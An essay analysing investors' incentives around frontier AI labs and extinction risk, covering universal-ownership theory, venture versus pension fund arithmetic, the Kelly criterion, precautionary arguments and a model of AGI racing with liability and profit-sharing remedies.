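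Gordon starts from portfolio theory, which Harry Markowitz developed in the 1950s. Investors can get rid of firm-specific risk by diversifying, so the market generally rewards them only for the risk that remains. An index fund therefore gains little by helping one of its companies do better. If Burger King improves its restaurants, it will probably take customers from McDonald's, and the fund owns both. But the fund can't diversify away a financial crisis or severe climate change, so it gains if either becomes less likely. Gordon more tentatively adds social instability as a third such risk.

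Suppose an activist investor buys shares in a large bank and demands that it take bigger risks. The activist may profit if the gamble works and can lose only its stake if the bank fails. An index fund also owns the companies that would suffer in the resulting crisis, as many did after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. Gordon says the fund should consider voting with the bank's managers, even if the activist's plan would raise the bank's own expected return.

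Diversification also encourages risk-taking, as it does in a venture fund. Gordon observes that diversified shareholders press managers to take more business risk, because the failure of one company hardly matters to them. The same pension fund may sensibly want each of its companies to take more risk and the financial system to be safer. These aims conflict when the risks a company takes endanger everyone else.

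Some scholars call such investors universal owners because they own a slice of nearly the whole economy. The term dates from the 1990s, when its proponents hoped that pension funds would care about pollution and job training in ways that the owner of a single company would not. Madison Condon, a legal scholar, considered a hypothetical case in which the asset manager BlackRock forced ExxonMobil and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40 percent, and their share prices fell by 20 percent as a result. BlackRock's holdings in the two companies would lose $6.3 billion, but she estimated that the rest of its portfolio would avoid $9.7 billion of climate damage. BlackRock would gain $3.4 billion overall, so it would have a financial reason to act even if it did not care about the public good.

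Gordon is wary of the more ambitious version. People who save through these funds have interests beyond their portfolios, and because the rich own most shares, a portfolio doesn't reflect many of the harms that fall on everyone else. Private companies that index funds can't buy also make up much of the economy, and governments will not give their powers to asset managers.

### The objections

Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, doubt that universal owners will sacrifice one company for the sake of the others. They give three reasons:

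- Rivals may undo the benefit. If ExxonMobil pumps less oil and a competitor pumps more, BlackRock has taken the loss and received nothing in return.
- Company law focuses on the single firm. Investors who make a company act against its own interests, for the good of their other holdings, risk being sued, and the risk grows as they become more effective.
- Asset managers run many portfolios for different clients and owe duties to each. A client whose fund specializes in energy would lose from a campaign that helped the clients in a broad index fund.

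Kahan and Rock expect universal owners to act separately and to defend each action as good for the company it affects. Having to make that defense rules out any measure that plainly costs the company money.

Gordon's reply, *Systematic Stewardship* (2023), is mainly about the law. Delaware courts have long let directors favor one group of shareholders, such as a controlling family or parent company. In a 1971 case, the oil company Sinclair made a subsidiary pay out large dividends, which Sinclair used to look for oil elsewhere. The court allowed it even though the subsidiary went short of cash. Gordon asks why directors who may accommodate a controlling owner may not also accommodate the diversified investors who own most of the shares. He thinks the real test is whether shareholders will keep electing directors who do this.

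He concedes much of the first objection. A foreign producer such as Saudi Aramco could easily replace the oil ExxonMobil stopped pumping, so investors might not support a cut unless they thought it would help bring about government limits. He thinks the obstacles to joint action by investors are practical.

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors had a duty to do what was best for the whole economy, because prudent investors diversify and their returns roughly follow it. A Delaware court rejected the claim in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. The judge thought earlier decisions hadn't mentioned this because it was so basic.

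According to *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), the shareholder had also pointed out that Meta's directors and controlling shareholder had concentrated investments in Meta, so their interests conflicted with those of diversified investors. That economic conflict exists however the law treats it. The ruling also leaves room for Gordon's claim, which is only that directors may serve diversified shareholders.

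In *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?*, Goshen and Hamdani (2023) focus more on whether universal owners would do the job well than on what the law permits. They argue that these investors lack both the incentive and the competence. Fund managers promise clients that they can do good without giving up any return, and then have to match the returns of funds that made no such promise. In 2022 oil and gas shares rose by 57 percent while the S&P index of large American companies fell by 19 percent, so a manager who had sold oil shares looked bad next to those who had kept them.

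The problem of competence arises because a risk to the whole economy may need a different solution at each company. An index fund with a small staff and thousands of holdings doesn't know how a particular steelmaker should cut its emissions, and it can't coordinate the economy either. Goshen and Hamdani accept that pressure from investors can change what companies do, and Gordon cites a study which found that engagement by the three largest index managers had reduced carbon emissions. But Goshen and Hamdani deny that such pressure can produce changes as large as the climate requires. They think that universal owners, which are very good at lobbying, would do the most good by lobbying for regulation.

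The objection about competence seems at least as strong for AI. Carbon emissions are easier to measure than the chance that a new model will cause a disaster, and an index fund has no special ability to judge a lab's safety tests. The objection about rivals depends on who owns them. An investor with shares in every leading lab could ask them all to slow down, but it would have no vote at a lab owned by a government or a founder.

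### From climate change to global catastrophe

In *Financing Our Final Hour*, a 2024 book chapter, Cambridge researchers Kemp, Belfield and colleagues apply universal ownership to global catastrophes, which they define as ranging from the death of 10 to 25 percent of humanity to extinction. They argue that a universal owner defeats itself by financing a company whose harm spreads through the whole economy. Trading can't fully protect the owner either. In one simulation of diversified portfolios that they cite, investors could protect themselves against less than half of climate risk.

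A second argument is that universities, churches and other institutions whose founders meant them to last forever have a duty to survive, so they shouldn't pay for things that might destroy them. Both arguments work best for disasters that the investor would live through, because after an extinction there would be no portfolio to protect.

Kemp and colleagues describe six tactics. Investors can vote against management, protest at shareholder meetings, ask governments for new rules, sell their shares, put money into safer alternatives, or buy a company outright to change it. They expect a campaign to succeed when there is an obvious villain and an attractive alternative, the campaign is well run, and investors have enough leverage over the companies. For advanced AI, they rated the first two conditions "mixed" and investors' leverage "medium", and they knew of no campaign. The labs that build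 dangerous systems also do much of the safety research, which makes them hard to cast as villains.

These ratings are rough judgements. For autonomous weapons, Kemp and colleagues answer the question about a villain with "yes" in one part of the chapter and "mixed" in another. They also admit that the profit-based case for restraint is less certain than the ethical one, and that people have rarely used universal ownership to argue publicly for restraint.

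One of their criteria counts against restraining frontier labs, because they see little hope of persuading a company to give up a dangerous activity that its whole business depends on. An arms manufacturer can stop making nuclear weapons and still sell aircraft. But Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Shareholders might persuade such a company to test its models more carefully, but would find it much harder to persuade it to stop building them.

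Investors have much more influence over a company when it is raising new money, as in a venture round or an IPO, than when they sell its listed shares. In that sale, another investor buys the shares and the company's bank balance doesn't change. But investors at the fundraising stage have less reason to use their influence for restraint.

### A venture fund and a pension fund

Suppose a lab worth $100 billion can add $20 billion to its value by skipping some safety tests. Skipping them creates a 1 percent chance of an accident that makes the lab worthless and takes 10 percent off the value of all other companies, which are together worth $70 trillion. The shortcut raises the lab's expected value by $18.8 billion and lowers the expected value of everything else by $70 billion.

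The table compares three investors. The first is a venture fund that owns 10 percent of the lab and, for simplicity, nothing else. The second is a pension fund that owns 0.1 percent of the lab and 0.1 percent of everything else. The third is a pension fund that supplied 5 percent of the venture fund's money and owns its share of the lab only through that fund.

| Investor | Average gain from the lab | Average loss elsewhere | Net effect |
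|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | $1,880 million | none | +$1,880 million |
| Pension fund with 0.1% of everything | $19 million | $70 million | −$51 million |
| Pension fund that is a limited partner | $75 million | $70 million | +$5 million |

The venture fund wants the lab to skip the tests, and the first pension fund wants it to run them. In his reply, Gordon drew the same contrast between a shareholder who can lose only its stake in a bank like Lehman Brothers and a diversified investor who suffers massive losses when the bank brings down the financial system. A real venture fund has other holdings, and if several are AI companies, it has some reason to worry about an accident that leads to regulation of them all. But it owns so little of the wider economy that most of the damage would still fall on others.

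The limited partner's position is less obvious. With these figures, an investor gains from the shortcut whenever its share of the lab is more than about 3.7 times its share of the rest of the economy. After the venture managers take their fifth of the profit, the limited partner has a claim on 0.4 percent of the lab's gains, four times its share of everything else, so it gains slightly from the shortcut. A pension fund with a small commitment to venture capital will be well below that ratio, but one that has made large gains from a frontier lab may not be.

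All the figures are invented, and if the accident were larger or more likely, the limited partner would oppose the shortcut. They also include only shareholders' losses, not the injuries and lost jobs of people who own no shares.

The two kinds of fund also have different time horizons. A venture fund hopes to sell its shares within ten or fifteen years, whereas a pension fund may owe money to people now in their twenties. If the accident came after the sale, the venture fund would keep its whole profit and the pension fund would still take the loss.

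### What limited partners could do

A limited partner has little say after it commits its money, so its best chance to influence a fund's managers is before it signs, when they still need that money. It could ask the managers not to invest in frontier labs, or to invest only in labs that accept certain safety conditions. Kemp and colleagues suggest conditions that might suit technologies with both good and bad uses, such as publishing contracts in areas of concern and holding board sessions on possible misuse.

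However, the managers might be unable to deliver. Venture investors have given up much of their control over start-ups to compete for founders, and a sought-after lab can take money from an investor who asks for less. A limited partner has a similar problem with the managers. Only a minority of funds beat the stock market, so the funds it most wants to join are the least likely to accept its conditions.

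When a lab lists its shares, pension funds and index funds can own it directly, but that may not give them much control either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic will elect most of the directors. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warned its structure may make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers.

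This arrangement also blocks the kind of activist that worries Gordon, one who buys shares and demands more risk. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Its directors therefore have more legal freedom to be cautious than Kahan and Rock's single-firm rule would suggest. But the directors, the trust and the founders decide whether to use that freedom, and a pension fund can do little more than try to persuade them.

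Limited partners could also lobby for rules that bind every lab, as Goshen and Hamdani recommend. At a climate summit in 2018, 420 investors managing over $32 trillion called for stringent cuts in emissions. Investors could make a similar appeal about AI without holding votes at any lab, and within the country that adopted the rules, no competitor could profit by ignoring them. But by the arithmetic above, a limited partner has a financial reason to join only if its stake in the labs, including holdings through venture funds, is small enough compared with the rest of its portfolio.

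## How is the end of the world different from a total loss?

A pension fund that owns a slice of the whole economy has reason to fear a crash, because it will still exist afterwards and have to pay pensions out of a damaged portfolio. After an extinction there would be no fund, no pensioners and no markets. In a venture fund's arithmetic, extinction is an ordinary total loss, even though it may seem like the worst one imaginable.

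### The same entry in the accounts

Suppose a fund puts $10 million into a frontier lab. If the lab loses its customers to a rival and goes bankrupt, the fund loses the $10 million, a return of 0x. If the lab's AI kills everyone, the return is also 0x, and limited liability caps the fund's loss at the same $10 million. A 1 percent chance of either event lowers the lab's expected return by the same amount.

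Markets can't correct for the risk of human extinction, because no price can rise to reflect it. An investor who expects a bank to fail can bet against its shares, and other people can take the falling price as a warning. But as the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Existential Risks* (2002), only a fool would bet on human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings.

### Why the ranking of investments stays the same

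Let R be an investment's expected return if humanity survives, and let q be the probability of extinction before the fund sells. If extinction makes every asset worthless, the expected return is

(1 − q) × R + q × 0 = (1 − q)R.

Every investment shrinks by the same factor, so the order doesn't change. The table uses the risky and safe companies from the earlier examples, and adds cash.

| Investment | No extinction risk | q = 10% | q = 50% |
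|---|---|---|---|
| Risky company | 2.5x | 2.25x | 1.25x |
| Safe company | 1.2x | 1.08x | 0.6x |
| Cash | 1x | 0.9x | 0.5x |

The same holds for the cautious person with the square-root utility function. That person's expected utility from a portfolio is (1 − q) times what it would be if humanity survived, plus q times the utility of being dead. The second term is the same whatever the portfolio contains, so it can't affect the choice.

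Cash is the better choice when a shock that investors would survive is likely enough, because cash keeps its value. Extinction would make cash as worthless as any other investment. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent should therefore hold the same investments as someone who puts it at zero. The pessimist might sensibly save less and spend more, but a fund manager has already promised to invest the money. So nobody can tell from a fund's holdings what its managers believe about extinction.

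All this assumes that the investment doesn't itself change q. Suppose that funding the lab raises the extinction risk by d. If the fund must put all its money into either the lab, at 2.5x, or the safe company, at 1.2x, it compares

(1 − q − d) × 2.5 with (1 − q) × 1.2.

When q is 10 percent, the lab has the higher expected return until d reaches 46.8 percentage points. So the ranking can change, but a fund that followed this arithmetic would not switch to the safe company until the chance of survival had fallen below 50 percent.

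A fund with other holdings has a little more to lose. Suppose it has $10 million in each of thirty companies, all with an expected return of 2.5x if humanity survives. With q at 10 percent, the portfolio is worth $675 million on average. If the fund replaces one company with a lab that has the same expected return but raises q by 1 percentage point, the average falls to $667.5 million, because the extra risk also applies to the other twenty-nine companies. The fund should prefer the harmless company unless the lab's expected return is above about 3.34x.

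Extinction risk does enter the calculation, but a percentage point of it costs the fund only $7.5 million, and only if the lab couldn't have raised the money from someone else.

### A small stake doesn't limit the harm

In a population of eight billion, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), gives a way to value this in money. By the usual measures of what people will pay for safety, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. For some 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion, over four million times the fund's $7.5 million. This total excludes people in other countries and those not yet born.

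Investors normally limit a loss by limiting their stake. If thirty funds split the lab's funding round equally, each risks a thirtieth as much money as a single fund would, but the extinction risk is still 1 percentage point. Ordinary companies can also do far more damage than their shareholders have invested, as the chemical leak showed, but that damage is limited, and other people survive to clean it up and sue the company.

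Spreading the money across many dangerous companies can make matters worse. If thirty labs each have an independent 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. Diversification protects the fund because each bankruptcy loses only part of its money, but each lab puts all of humanity at risk.

The difference is between a sum and a product. If x₁ to xₙ are the return multiples of n equal holdings, the fund receives

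(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n.

A zero removes one term and leaves the others alone. These losses are separable. For survival, let s be 1 for a company that leaves humanity alive and 0 for one that doesn't. Humanity's survival is then

s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ,

and a single zero makes the whole product zero, however well the other companies behave. That loss is inseparable.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) recommends dividing money equally among several investments to protect against one's own mistakes, and reducing the total invested if the investments are related. It would apply the same rule to pollution by releasing small amounts of many unrelated substances, because a body or an ecosystem can often recover from a small dose of a substance that would destroy it in a large dose.

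That advice works if the danger itself is smaller. A lab with a thirtieth of the computing power might be harmless, but buying a thirtieth of a large lab doesn't make the lab any smaller.

### Trying again after a failure

Venture investors also rely on being able to try again. They lose money on one company, learn something, and back another.

Bostrom argues that none of this works for existential risks, his term for threats that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently cripple its future. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by suffering many of them, but nobody can learn from an extinction. Safety therefore depends on foreseeing the danger and paying to prevent it without any experience of it. He also expects markets to supply too little prevention because it is a public good, so whoever pays bears the whole cost while everyone on Earth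 shares the benefit.

Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some people had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it couldn't have, but Bostrom still counts the test as a risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. The test was only useful as an experiment if the atmosphere didn't ignite, because otherwise nobody would have been left to use the result.

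Bostrom accepts that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the danger from a giant one. Minor AI accidents might also give useful warnings, if a catastrophic accident would have similar causes. But Bostrom thinks most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

Repetition also makes ruin more likely, since it only has to happen once. If each round of some activity carries a 1 percent chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. That leaves a 63 percent chance of ruin, the same as a fund's chance of getting at least one winner from 100 companies that each have a 1 percent chance of enormous success.

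Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any real risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, because even a risk of one in ten thousand becomes a near-certainty if it is taken repeatedly. This is true if the risk stays the same each time. If it starts at 1 percent and halves with every round, the chance of surviving forever is about 98 percent. A society that makes each dangerous step much safer than the last may therefore avoid ruin, but it has to learn how to do so without ever observing the failure it is trying to prevent.

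### Kelly's rule

The standard mathematics of repeated betting comes from John Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Kelly, who was studying communication channels at Bell Labs, imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire.

Suppose the gambler wins each double-or-nothing bet with probability p and always stakes a fraction f of the money in hand. A win multiplies the gambler's capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long series of bets, the logarithm of the capital grows at an average rate per bet of

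G = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

In an even-money bet, the expected logarithm of a gambler's wealth is highest when f = 2p − 1, where f is the fraction staked and p is the chance of winning. A gambler with a 60 percent chance of winning should stake 20 percent of the money each time, and one with a 51 percent chance should stake 2 percent. No gambler who might lose should stake everything, because a single loss would leave nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

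Staking everything still gives the highest average. The table shows the results after 100 bets for a gambler with a 51 percent chance of winning each bet.

| Stake each time | Average final capital | Typical (median) final capital | Chance of having any money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7.2x | 0x | about 6 in 10³⁰ |
| 2 percent | 1.04x | 1.02x | 100% |

The average of 7.2x comes entirely from a gambler who wins all 100 bets and multiplies the original stake by about 10³⁰. Kelly wrote that the high average would be "little comfort", since anyone who played this way indefinitely would go broke with probability one.

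He also described a case in which maximizing the average is right. If the gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week and won't let him reinvest his winnings, he should put the dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected value. A bad week costs him a dollar and doesn't affect the next week's bet. A venture fund is much more like this second gambler. It puts a limited amount into each company and pays most of its winnings to its limited partners, so a failed company doesn't reduce what the others can earn.

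### Samuelson's objection

Kelly said that his rule had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades disputing that the rule was a good way to choose. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, first published in 1979, Samuelson (2011) conceded that a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up ahead of someone who follows different tastes for risk. But it doesn't follow that the other person has chosen badly. Someone who values every dollar equally should prefer a strategy that returns 7.2x on average to one that returns 1.04x, however rarely the first pays off.

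Samuelson had also attacked the idea that a risky bet becomes safe if you make it often enough. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, he pointed out that a person who would be hurt by losing $100 would be hurt much more by losing $10,000 over a hundred bets. A fund is safer when it divides a fixed sum among thirty companies, but making thirty extra bets of the original size would increase the amount at risk.

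Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends Kelly's rule but accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. In one of Ziemba's simulations, investors followed the rule exactly through 700 independent bets, each with an average profit of 14 percent on the stake. Out of 1,000 attempts, 166 turned $1,000 into more than $100,000. The unluckiest investor lost over 98 percent, ending with $18, but could still place another bet, which is impossible after losing 100 percent.

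In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026) largely side with Paul Samuelson (the co-author is Larry Samuelson, a different economist). They study people who choose a strategy once and keep it for a very long time. Kelly's advice was to plan for the typical run of good and bad years, but Eden and colleagues show that for most utility functions the best strategy depends on extremely unlikely runs, because their effects are so large. Someone only mildly averse to risk ends up planning for an implausibly lucky future and will almost certainly be disappointed. A very cautious person plans for an implausibly bad one and gives up the chance of great wealth. The model also covers populations, where ruin means extinction. Eden and colleagues decline to say which attitude to risk is right.

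So Kelly's mathematics alone can't show that staking everything is wrong. Someone also has to judge how bad it would be to have nothing left. For a gambler's savings, that judgment is a matter of taste, and most people's tastes agree with Kelly. The cautious person with the square-root utility function would refuse a single all-or-nothing bet at 51 percent odds, because they would value it the same as a guaranteed 0.52x. When a bet risks human extinction, the person who places it makes that judgment on behalf of everyone else.

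### Double or nothing with the Earth

Sam Bankman-Fried was willing to make that judgement. In January 2022, ten months before his exchange, FTX, collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). Bankman-Fried described himself as a fairly pure utilitarian, someone who thinks the right action is the one that produces the most total welfare. He also felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about welfare, so that a 50% chance of two happy worlds and a 50% chance of none is as good as one happy world for certain.

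Cowen offered Bankman-Fried a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried accepted on the condition that the second Earth was not a planet people would have settled anyway, though he asked how anyone could know that the game worked as described. Cowen objected that Bankman-Fried would gamble the world into nonexistence. "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence," Bankman-Fried replied, referring to a puzzle about a coin-tossing game whose average payout is infinite, although it nearly always pays very little.

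The arithmetic is the same as for the gambler who stakes everything. After ten rounds, there is about one chance in 840 that anything is left, in which case there are 1,024 Earths. The average across all outcomes is therefore 1.22 Earths, and it rises by 2 percent with each further round. Under the Kelly criterion, the stake would be 2 percent of the world, but the game requires staking all of it.

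Bankman-Fried's answer has a flaw even on his own terms. For any fixed number of rounds, playing them all gives the highest average number of Earths. But a player who never stops ends up with no Earths with probability one, so the average outcome of that plan is zero. A series of decisions that each look like an improvement can add up to the worst plan available. An expected-value maximizer therefore needs some reason to stop, but the rule that recommends playing the first round also recommends playing every later one.

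Bankman-Fried counted the destruction of the Earth as the loss of an Earth, whereas the venture fund counts it as the loss of $10 million. Someone who shared his principles might well refuse to fund a lab that a venture fund would back, because few real technologies offer anything like a second Earth in return. His mistake, if it is one, was to treat the only world there is as one unit among many that a player could win or lose.

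*Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) quotes a report that Judge Lewis Kaplan, sentencing Sam Bankman-Fried for fraud in March 2024, called him a man willing to flip a coin on the continued existence of life on Earth. His crime was spending customers' money, and Cowen's thought experiment is not evidence of that. But FTX's customers, like the people on Cowen's imaginary Earth, hadn't agreed to the bet.

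### A rule against ruin

Taleb and colleagues would ban such bets. If an action might cause severe and irreversible harm to a whole system, such as humanity or the biosphere, they want its supporters to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough for harm that stays local, so they accept small amounts of nuclear power, because even a bad meltdown damages a limited area. But they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed. In their view, scientific uncertainty is a reason for more caution, since it widens the range of possible outcomes and makes ruin more likely.

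Their argument rests partly on how repeated risks accumulate and partly on the size of the harm. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, so permanent ruin counts as infinite harm. Any chance of it, however small, therefore outweighs any finite benefit.

Taleb and colleagues' precautionary rule allows risks with bounded losses, which they think produce most progress. They have a good answer to the common complaint that, because nothing is completely safe, anyone who consistently followed a precautionary rule would never cross the road. A pedestrian's fatal mistake doesn't spread to other pedestrians, who may even learn from it to be careful. The rule would also leave most venture capital alone.

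The claim about infinite harm is weaker. Suppose that building an advanced AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and that not building it leaves a 2 percent chance of extinction from a pandemic the AI would have prevented. If extinction is infinitely bad, both choices are infinitely bad and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. If extinction is enormously but finitely bad, building the AI is better. Taleb and colleagues warn against fighting one risk of ruin with a new technology that may carry another, because interventions in complex systems tend to have unforeseen effects. That may often be right, but it depends on how interventions turn out, which the mathematics of ruin doesn't establish.

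The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticized the precautionary principle for relying on a false belief that nature is benign. Taleb and colleagues reply that they only trust nature's track record, since life has survived billions of years of small variations. Twelve years earlier, Bostrom thought the sensible core of the principle was that people must act on their best estimate of a risk even when they can't be sure it exists. He warned that stronger versions, such as rules about who bears the burden of proof, can easily become too simple.

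### Investors would die too

Extinction would kill the fund's managers too, so they would lose more than the $10 million investment. By Jones's measure, ten partners would together pay $1 million to avoid a 1 percent chance that they all die. Rich people would probably pay more. If each partner would pay a hundred times as much, the total is $100 million. In that case they would be foolish to make the $10 million investment, which at an expected 2.5x would add $15 million to the fund's average profit and $3 million to their carried interest.

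Self-preservation therefore restrains investors when they believe their own decision matters a great deal, but the restraint weakens quickly when they don't. If they think their money raises the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, the same ten rich partners would pay only $100,000 to avoid that increase, and the $3 million looks attractive again. The cost to Americans alone would still be about $34 billion.

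Fear of death also doesn't make people as careful as humanity might want. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger ones. A selfish person gives no weight to the future generations who would never be born. If AI could also cure old age, a selfish seventy-year-old would have a strong reason to want it deployed soon.

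### Refusing also has a cost

Without advanced AI, people might miss out on medicine it could discover. SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* explains how Jones has modelled the trade-off between such benefits and the risk of extinction. With a logarithmic utility function, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 50-fold rise in consumption. With more risk aversion, Jones finds that they would accept 2 percent or less, because people who are already rich gain little from more goods. If AI halves death rates, however, even very cautious people would accept a risk of about 25 percent.

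Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes much further. The paper compares building AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day without it. In its simplest model, people now have 40 years left to live on average. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. An immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone raises average life expectancy if

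(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom considers only people alive today and sets aside the future generations whose loss his 2002 paper emphasized. The model also adds up life expectancy person by person, so it treats extinction as eight billion separate deaths. By that measure, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people chosen at random, although some 240 million people would survive the second disaster and could have descendants.

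The comparison with never building AI also leaves out the option of waiting. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best plan is often to delay for a few years, and sometimes for much longer if the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65, calls the case for speeding up abhorrent in present circumstances.

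Jones and Bostrom are right to weigh the possible deaths of everyone alive against the benefits of advanced AI, even if their numbers are wrong. That comparison could justify building it, just as a patient can sensibly choose dangerous surgery, and the mathematics of ruin doesn't rule this out. A venture fund's expected return can't justify the same decision, because it relies on a rule for separable losses, where one failure leaves the other holdings intact, and extinction would destroy them all. A fund manager could know that a lab has an expected return of 2.5x and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and still not know whether anyone should build its technology. That depends on how many deaths the technology could prevent, how quickly a delay would make it safer, and how much the loss of all future generations matters, none of which affects the fund's expected return.

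## If one investor refuses, does another take its place?

A fund manager who accepts that a lab might kill everyone can still defend investing in it by arguing that the lab would otherwise get the same money from somebody else. Refusing would then leave the danger unchanged, and the limited partners would miss the profit. Testing this defence requires comparing what happens if the fund invests with what happens if it refuses and everyone else has had time to respond.

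Suppose a fund's $10 million would raise the extinction risk by d if nobody else could supply the money, and other investors would replace a share k of it. Refusing then lowers the risk by

(1 − k)d.

If k is 1, the manager is right. But suppose, as before, that the money raises the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, which by Jones's measure costs Americans about $34 billion. If other investors replaced 99 percent of the money, refusing would still spare Americans $340 million of that cost, while the fund would give up about $15 million of expected profit. Both figures ignore whatever good the lab's technology might do. So the defence works only if replacement is almost complete. Refusing could also increase the risk if the new investor cares less about safety.

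Some labs reason about their models in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments, notes that some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If two labs release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its model adds little to the danger from the other's, but the public still faces that danger.

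### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a replacement argument about the developers themselves. The paper, revised in May 2026, models two players, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the runner-up. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

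- V is the prize, the economic value of a safe AGI.
- S is the runner-up's share of the prize.
- π is the chance that the AGI is safe.
- I is the sunk cost that the leader pays to deploy it.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player.

More time for safety research raises π, but at any given moment it is the same for both players. The leader's expected payoff is

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

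and the runner-up's is

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The runner-up avoids the cost of deployment but suffers the same catastrophe. A player deploys once leading is better than following, so the threshold is where L equals F. The term (1 − π)D appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

V = I / [π(1 − 2S)].

If π is 0.8, S is 0.1 and I is 10, the players race for any prize worth more than about 15.6, however bad the catastrophe would be.

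| Cost of catastrophe, D | Players race above | Each player's expected payoff at that point | Leader breaks even at | Both together break even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.6 | −18.75 | 41.7 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 15.6 | −198.75 | 291.7 | 512.5 |

If neither player deployed, both would get zero. But each deploys because it believes the other will deploy anyway and that it can't escape the consequences.

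Tan calls the range between the racing threshold and the leader's break-even point the "suicide region". When D is 100, it runs from 15.6 to 41.7. Raising D to 1,000 moves the upper end to 291.7, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players race at an expected loss.

The definition of the suicide region is narrower than the name suggests, because it uses only the leader's own payoff. If the prize is worth 50, the leader expects a profit, but the two players together expect a loss. A planner acting for both would forbid deployment, yet this case falls outside the region. The paper also makes an algebra error in its condition for when the region exists. The two thresholds imply that it exists whenever D is greater than SI/[(1 − 2S)(1 − π)], which is only 6.25 here. Correcting the error doesn't affect the cancellation.

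### Changing the payoffs

Tan considers two ways to slow the race. One is a liability that only the leader pays, so it doesn't cancel out. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), a liability of 2D raises the racing threshold to where deployment is worthwhile for both players together. With D at 100, the leader would have to put up 200, and the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 62.5.

Since nobody could collect the money after an extinction, Tan wants the leader to post it in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan admits that no company or country could post twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller sum would still raise the threshold.

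The liability result is weaker than the paper claims. At the new threshold of 62.5, each player still expects to lose 20. The leader now breaks even only at 87.5, so there is still a suicide region by the paper's definition. Deployment breaks even overall only if we count the forfeited money as a gain to whoever receives it.

Sharing the prize works better in the model. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement to share extraordinary profits from AI, and calculates the share the runner-up would need:

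S = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D].

When D is 100, the runner-up needs 40 percent of the prize. The racing threshold is again 62.5, but both players now break even at that threshold, so the suicide region disappears. When D is 1,000, the runner-up needs almost 49 percent. If the players split the prize equally, neither ever has a reason to deploy first.

Some people hope that a limited AI disaster, or warning shot, would frighten developers into cooperating. Tan expects it to have little effect unless it leads to new rules about liability or sharing, because a higher estimate of D does not change the threshold. But developers might also learn from a disaster that their systems are less safe than they had thought. If their estimate of π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold would double to 31.25, because a dangerous AGI is also less likely to win anyone a prize.

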